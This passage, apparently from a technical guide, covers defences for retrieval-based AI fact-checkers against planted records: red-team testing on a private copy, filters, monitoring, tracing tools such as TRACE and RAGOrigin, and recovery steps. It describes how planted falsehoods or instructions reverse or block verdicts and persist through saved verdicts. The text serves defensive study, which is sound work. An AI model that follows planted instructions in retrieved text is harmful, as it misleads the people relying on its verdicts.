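| 5 | 3–6 | Supported | Not enough information |
| 6 | 2–7 | Supported | Supported |

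Under the stricter system, a false verdict requires six planted records instead of four, but two are now enough to block the true verdict. Raising the required lead further would make false verdicts harder to obtain and true ones easier to block.

The closest experimental evidence comes from the test in which Yu and colleagues told a model to look for contradictions. The model answered "I don't know" to 82% of the questions with planted evidence, including some where good evidence was available. The attacker in that test wanted a wrong answer, so an attack designed to cause abstention might cause more of it. The 82% is only a rough figure, though. The model also endorsed the planted claim on 24% of the questions, which brings the total to 106%, so some answers may have counted as both.

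The best protection is to let only approved sources create a conflict. Under the rule above, an unapproved hibiscus note can neither change the verdict nor block it. An attacker would have to get a record through a factual review. One such record would be enough to block a verdict, though producing a false verdict would take at least two. When a single approved record alone prevents a verdict, the system should send the case to a person and show them that record first.

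An attacker could also flood the review queue, or create a conflict the day before an election and rely on the review delay. Ordering the queue by how widely each claim is spreading would keep obscure submissions from crowding out urgent ones. If a person has already published a verdict, it should stay visible during the review, with a note that someone has disputed it.

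## Testing the system, finding planted records and undoing their effects

Most of the attack studies described so far planted text directly in the store. An operator can learn more by testing their own system, including the forms and reviewers that a real attacker would have to get past.

### A test on a private copy

The test needs a private copy of the whole system, with the same records, search settings, models and review rules. Nothing from the copy should reach the public or flow back into the real archive. The procedure has five steps:

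1. Choose claims with settled verdicts that the system already judges correctly, half of them true and half false. Low-stakes claims, such as the year a bridge opened, do the least harm if a test record leaks.
2. Run each claim several times without test records, to see how often the verdict changes by itself.
3. For each claim, write a test record that favours the wrong verdict, using a falsehood in some and an instruction in others. Write an honest control record of similar length on the same subject. Give every record a random identifier in a field that reviewers, the search and the model can't see.
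4. Submit the records through the forms, imports and correction requests that contributors use. Reviewers should know that tests take place but not which submissions are tests. The software sends any test record they approve to the private copy only.
5. Run the claims again, with the test records and then with the controls, and note what happened at each stage.

The controls show how many failures would have happened anyway. In *MemDoctor* (2026), a study of errors in AI agents' memory, an agent gave wrong answers in 8% of 320 trials when its search results included a distracting record. The error rate was the same after a harmless control change, so the distracting record had no visible effect.

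The operator should report each stage separately. The results below are invented, for 200 test records:

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accepted the record | 60 of 200 submitted | 30% |
| The search returned it for the target claim | 45 of 60 accepted | 75% |
| The verdict reversed | 9 of 45 retrieved | 20% |
| The verdict changed to "not enough information" | 12 of 45 retrieved | 27% |

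Overall, 9 of 200 records (4.5%) reversed a verdict. This rate depends heavily on the reviewers. If they had approved every record and the rates at later stages had stayed the same, 15% of the records would have reversed a verdict and another 20% would have blocked one. Reversals and blocked verdicts need separate counts because an attacker may only want to block a verdict.

If reviewers reject almost every test record, too few will remain to measure the later stages. The operator can then add more records directly to the copy and report those results separately.

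The operator also needs to measure accuracy on clean data, using several hundred ordinary claims and no test records. A system that answered "not enough information" to everything would never reverse a verdict, so the operator should count correct, wrong and missing verdicts with each defence on and off. The same report should include the number of honest control records that reviewers rejected.

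### What 300 tests without a failure prove

Suppose 300 independent tests produce no reversed verdicts. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A system that fails about 1% of the time would therefore still pass such a test about one time in twenty. When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate, so lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

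The tests have to be independent, and trying several records on one claim doesn't guarantee that. If honest evidence covers a claim well, for example, all the records aimed at it may fail for the same reason. An operator who tries four records on each of 300 claims has 1,200 results, but the safest limit is still the one for 300 tests, about 1%, rather than 0.25%.

Even 1% is optimistic, because the calculation holds only if future attacks resemble the test records. A real attacker can look for a weakness the tests missed, then use it repeatedly. *SearchInject* (Zhou, Jing and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that testing with a fixed set of attacks can overstate how well a defence works. A better test is to give someone a description of the defences and several attempts per claim, then report the best attack they found and how many attempts it took.

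### A filter tuned to a fixed error rate

SearchInject filters search results before they enter a model's prompt. The search ranks 100 candidates, and the filter scores each one on its relevance, signs that someone wrote it to rank well, and how much it resembles an instruction. The filter works down the list, skipping any candidate whose score exceeds a threshold, until it has accepted ten.

Zhou and colleagues used calibration data to choose the threshold that caught the most planted pages while wrongly withholding no more than 0.5% of clean ones. It caught 80.4% of the planted pages and withheld 0.498% of the clean ones. Without changing it, they then tested the threshold on 300 new queries from SciFact, with four kinds of planted page per query.

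| Search method | Planted page in the top ten, no filter | Planted page in the top ten, with filter | Clean documents wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.59% |
| Latent semantic analysis, an older method based on word patterns | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.65% |
| Both combined | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.62% |

The filter removed most planted pages and barely reduced the quality of the clean search results. However, it exceeded the 0.5% limit with all three methods, which shows that a limit set on one batch of data may not hold on the next. Operators who want to keep losses below 0.5% should choose a stricter target during calibration and keep measuring afterwards.

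An average can also hide errors that fall mostly on one contributor. Zhou and colleagues warn that the same publisher's pages might be withheld repeatedly. In the hibiscus archive, this could happen to the heart charity, because advice such as "don't stop your tablets" is phrased as an instruction. Counting wrongly withheld records by contributor would reveal the problem.

The tests covered a narrow range of attacks. Every planted page carried an instruction, so the results don't apply to planted falsehoods. The instructions in the final test were of new types, but all four ways of constructing a page had already been used in developing the filter. No attacker adapted to the filter, and none of the search methods used a current embedding model. Some instructions also got through much more often than average. With the combined search, requests phrased as questions about sentiment still reached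 the top ten half the time.

The study did not show that the filter prevents wrong answers. In a follow-up with two small models and 104 planted pages, the filter kept 83 of the pages out of the prompt. But Zhou and colleagues could not confirm that either model followed a planted instruction even without the filter, so they could not measure whether the filter made attacks less successful.

### Signals worth monitoring

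Some planted records will get past the tests and the filters, so the operator also has to watch the live system. The signals below are design suggestions and have not been tested as detectors.

A burst of new records or edits on one claim is the simplest signal, but a threshold set too low causes many false alarms. Suppose each topic normally gets two new records a month, arriving independently. The chance that a topic gets five or more in a month is about 5%, so an archive with 1,000 topics would have about 50 false alarms a month. With a threshold of eight, it would have about one. The actual number would be higher because news events also cause bursts.

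A verdict that depends on one new record is a more specific signal of planting. If the evidence includes a record less than, say, 30 days old, the software can check the claim again without it. If the hibiscus verdict is "supported" with the research note and "refuted" without it, a person should review the note before the verdict goes out. Two planted records can defeat this check by supporting each other, so the software should also check the claim with all the new records removed.

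The operator can also watch for a verdict that contradicts one already published, and for a sudden rise in "not enough information" results on one topic. Such a rise may be the only visible sign of an attacker who wants to block verdicts.

### Tracing a bad verdict to its records

Once someone reports a wrong verdict, the investigation starts from the log. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a method that saves the question, the answer, and the exact text that entered the prompt, with the start and end of each passage. Investigators can then mask a suspect passage and run the same prompt again. If the wrong answer disappears, it depended on that passage. The method can narrow the search to a phrase, which helps when someone has added one false sentence to an otherwise good record.

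Asking the model what went wrong is much less reliable. *MemDoctor* altered values in an agent's memory, and the model found nothing wrong in two-thirds of cases. When told that the answer was wrong, it mostly attributed the error to the answering step, because the altered record appeared to support the answer.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, offer an automated approach called TRACE. It measures how strongly each token in the retrieved documents affects the model's output:

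influence(*x*) = ‖∇ₓ log P(*y* | text)‖

Here *x* is the token's embedding and *y* is a fixed phrase that would begin an answer. The value is large if a small change to *x* would make that phrase much more or less likely. TRACE looks for influential words that recur across several documents, then repeats the measurement with each of those words as the predicted output. If influential words still recur, it raises an alert. The recurring words often reveal the answer the attacker wanted.

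The tests used the PoisonedRAG attack on question answering, planting five documents for each question and retrieving five. At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected 95% to 99% of attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the dataset, and took about 1.2 seconds per question. RAGForensics, an earlier tool that uses a language model to identify planted documents, detected 92% to 96% and took about nine seconds.

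At a more balanced setting, TRACE caught 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions, averaged over three models. As with the filter in the earlier calculation, false alarms would far outnumber correct alerts when attacks are rare, so Chen and colleagues recommend TRACE only as a first screen before further investigation.

TRACE is a poor match for fact-checking in other ways too. It looks for repetition, so its tests did not cover a single planted record. It also has trouble when honest sources agree, raising false alarms 39% of the time on 17 questions with at least three honest passages supporting the correct answer. Chen and colleagues did not test it on true-or-false verdicts. Operators who rent a commercial model usually can't get the internal measurements that TRACE needs.

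*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, a tool that starts from a reported wrong answer and needs no access to the model's internals. It ranks the stored records by similarity to the question and gives them to the model one block at a time, starting with the most similar, until at least half of the blocks no longer produce the wrong answer. Searching past the top *k* records matters because an attacker may have planted others that ranked just below them, and these would move up once staff deleted the first ones.

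RAGOrigin then scores each record in those blocks on how similar it is to the question, how well its text predicts the question, and how likely it makes the wrong answer. It averages the scores and splits the records into two groups, treating the higher-scoring group as planted. Across five datasets and nine attacks, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of honest records and missed at most 1% of planted ones. After the researchers removed the flagged records, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Each trace took about two seconds and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

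In the same study, RAGForensics did well against attacks that planted a false answer, but attacks designed to make the system refuse to answer still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time after the clean-up. Zhang and colleagues explain that instructions in the planted text misled the language model that was looking for it. An investigator's tools can therefore be vulnerable to the same text as the fact-checker.

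These results come from questions with many possible wrong answers, where a block of records that reproduces the same error is strong evidence. A fact-checker has only three verdicts, so honest records could produce the same wrong verdict by chance. Comparing the justifications as well as the verdicts should help. RAGOrigin also assumes that users report errors honestly, and its clustering always yields a suspicious group. A reviewer should first confirm that the verdict was wrong, because a false complaint could lead staff to remove good evidence.

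### How a wrong verdict outlives the record behind it

Finding and deleting the planted record may not be enough if the fact-checker saves its verdicts and later retrieves them as evidence. In this invented sequence, the archive treats a saved verdict like any other earlier fact-check:

| Day | What happens | What the archive now contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planted note leads to a verdict of "supported" on the claim that hibiscus tea can replace blood-pressure tablets | The note and verdict A |
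| 8 | Someone submits the claim that patients who drink the tea can stop their tablets. The search returns the note and verdict A, and the system answers "supported" | The note and verdicts A and B |
| 15 | Staff discover that the trial never happened and delete the note | Verdicts A and B |
| 16 | A third version of the claim arrives. The search returns two earlier verdicts that agree, and the system answers "supported" | Verdicts A, B and C |

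The note doesn't appear in the log for verdict C, so a search for verdicts that used the note directly would find A and B but miss C. Someone who checked C's evidence would find two fact-checks that agree, with nothing to show that both relied on the same invented trial.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a similar process in AI agents that learn from their own experience. An agent follows a mistaken rule, records what it did, and later derives the same mistake from those records. Deleting the rule doesn't correct the records. Wang and colleagues found links between earlier and later rules that are consistent with this process but don't prove that one caused the other. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a more direct test, SkillJack. According to SkillJack's abstract, 80% of attacks carried out through an agent's learned skills survived deletion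 of the original poisoned records.

Wang and colleagues propose keeping the original records but discarding the guidance that the agent derives from them after each task. This gave the highest success rate in seven of nine combinations of model and task set, although the tasks were simulated chores, shopping and science exercises. A fact-checker can apply the same idea by using saved verdicts only to find the evidence behind them. It would then judge that evidence again and ignore any verdict whose evidence was gone. This requires another model call, but it would have stopped the sequence above on day 16.

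### The order of recovery

The order matters because a system that is still accepting records and saving verdicts can create new copies while staff remove the old ones.

1. **Freeze writes.** Stop new records, edits, imports and saved verdicts, at least on the affected subject. Save a copy of the store and logs for the investigation.
2. **Withdraw the record.** Move every version of it to quarantine, along with other unreviewed records from the same account or origin.
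3. **Remove its copies.** Clear its passages and embeddings from the search indexes, and its text from caches, translations and summaries. Tell partners who import the archive.
4. **Find every verdict that used it.** Include verdicts based on a summary or an earlier verdict, and those where the search returned the record but the justification didn't cite it.
5. **Rerun those verdicts.** Start with the oldest, and keep the others out of the evidence until someone has checked them.
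6. **Publish corrections.** State the old verdict, the new one and the reason, in every place where the old verdict appeared.

Staff can allow writes again once they have closed the route the attacker used. Until the reruns finish, the affected claims should show a notice that the verdict is under review.

The third step needs the provenance links described earlier. *MemTX* (2026), a design for agents' memory, follows these links from a withdrawn record to everything derived from it, and quarantines summaries and index entries until the system can rebuild them from the remaining sources. It can't repair anything whose origin nobody recorded. *Always-On Agents* (2026) makes the same point about summaries that have lost their links. Caches can keep serving a withdrawn record for hours. *5W1H+Which* (2026), which proposes a maintenance procedure for knowledge bases, requires the system to block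 content in caches and summaries as soon as someone revokes permission to use it, and the same rule makes sense for planted records.

Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, measured how much retracted material remains after a simple deletion. A language model built a network of facts and summaries from 300 cancer-research abstracts, including 61 from papers that journals had retracted. Before any clean-up, 32.2% of searches returned at least one item that should have been removed. Deleting only the facts taken directly from the retracted papers reduced this to 28.0%, because the connections and summaries built on those facts remained.

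Choudhary's solution is to have the model list, for each item it creates, the alternative sets of evidence that would each be enough to support it. The item is kept after a deletion if at least one set is untouched. Suppose a summary includes the claims that hibiscus tea slightly lowers blood pressure and that it replaces tablets. When the planted note is deleted, the first claim can stay because the wiki passage supports it without the note, but the second must be removed.

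Using these lists reduced contaminated searches to 0.8%. The lists for whole summaries were often wrong, usually because evidence for one sentence was enough to keep the entire summary. Deleting every affected summary reduced contaminated searches to 0.4%. A separate list for each sentence was accurate enough to keep most of the good text. These tests used small collections and models from one company. They also checked whether the model would write the same item again, not whether the remaining sources supported it.

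A model can give different results from the same evidence, so a single rerun of a verdict doesn't show whether the planted record made the difference. When Choudhary built the network twice from identical abstracts, the two versions differed in 29,475 items, nearly five times the 6,248 that changed when the retracted papers were left out. Running each claim on the private copy five times with the record and five times without it would give a clearer answer. If the verdict varies across the runs without the record, a person should review it.

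Withdrawing evidence can also make a new verdict possible. If a planted record conflicted with other evidence, for example, the system may have answered "not enough information" on claims it can now settle. These claims belong in the reruns too, even though nobody would have reported their verdicts as false.

Operators can practise the whole procedure with the marked test records. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agents' memory, reports a recovery test with 30 planted entries and scores the result as follows:

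recovery = harmonic mean(*E*, *U*) × *R*

*E* measures how much of the planted material is gone, *U* how much useful material remains, and *R* how well the store resists the return of planted material. Doing nothing and wiping the whole store both score zero. If a drill removed 90% of the planted records, kept 95% of the honest ones and scored 0.8 for *R*, the overall score would be about 0.74.

*memorywire* tested detectors that scan text for signs of an attack as a way to recover from planted entries. They scored only 0.036, because the entries were plausible falsehoods. Provenance and rollback worked far better. But no automatic method that spared the rest of the store could remove an instruction embedded in a genuine record from a trusted source, because deleting the record would also have deleted the true fact in it. A person has to edit such records.
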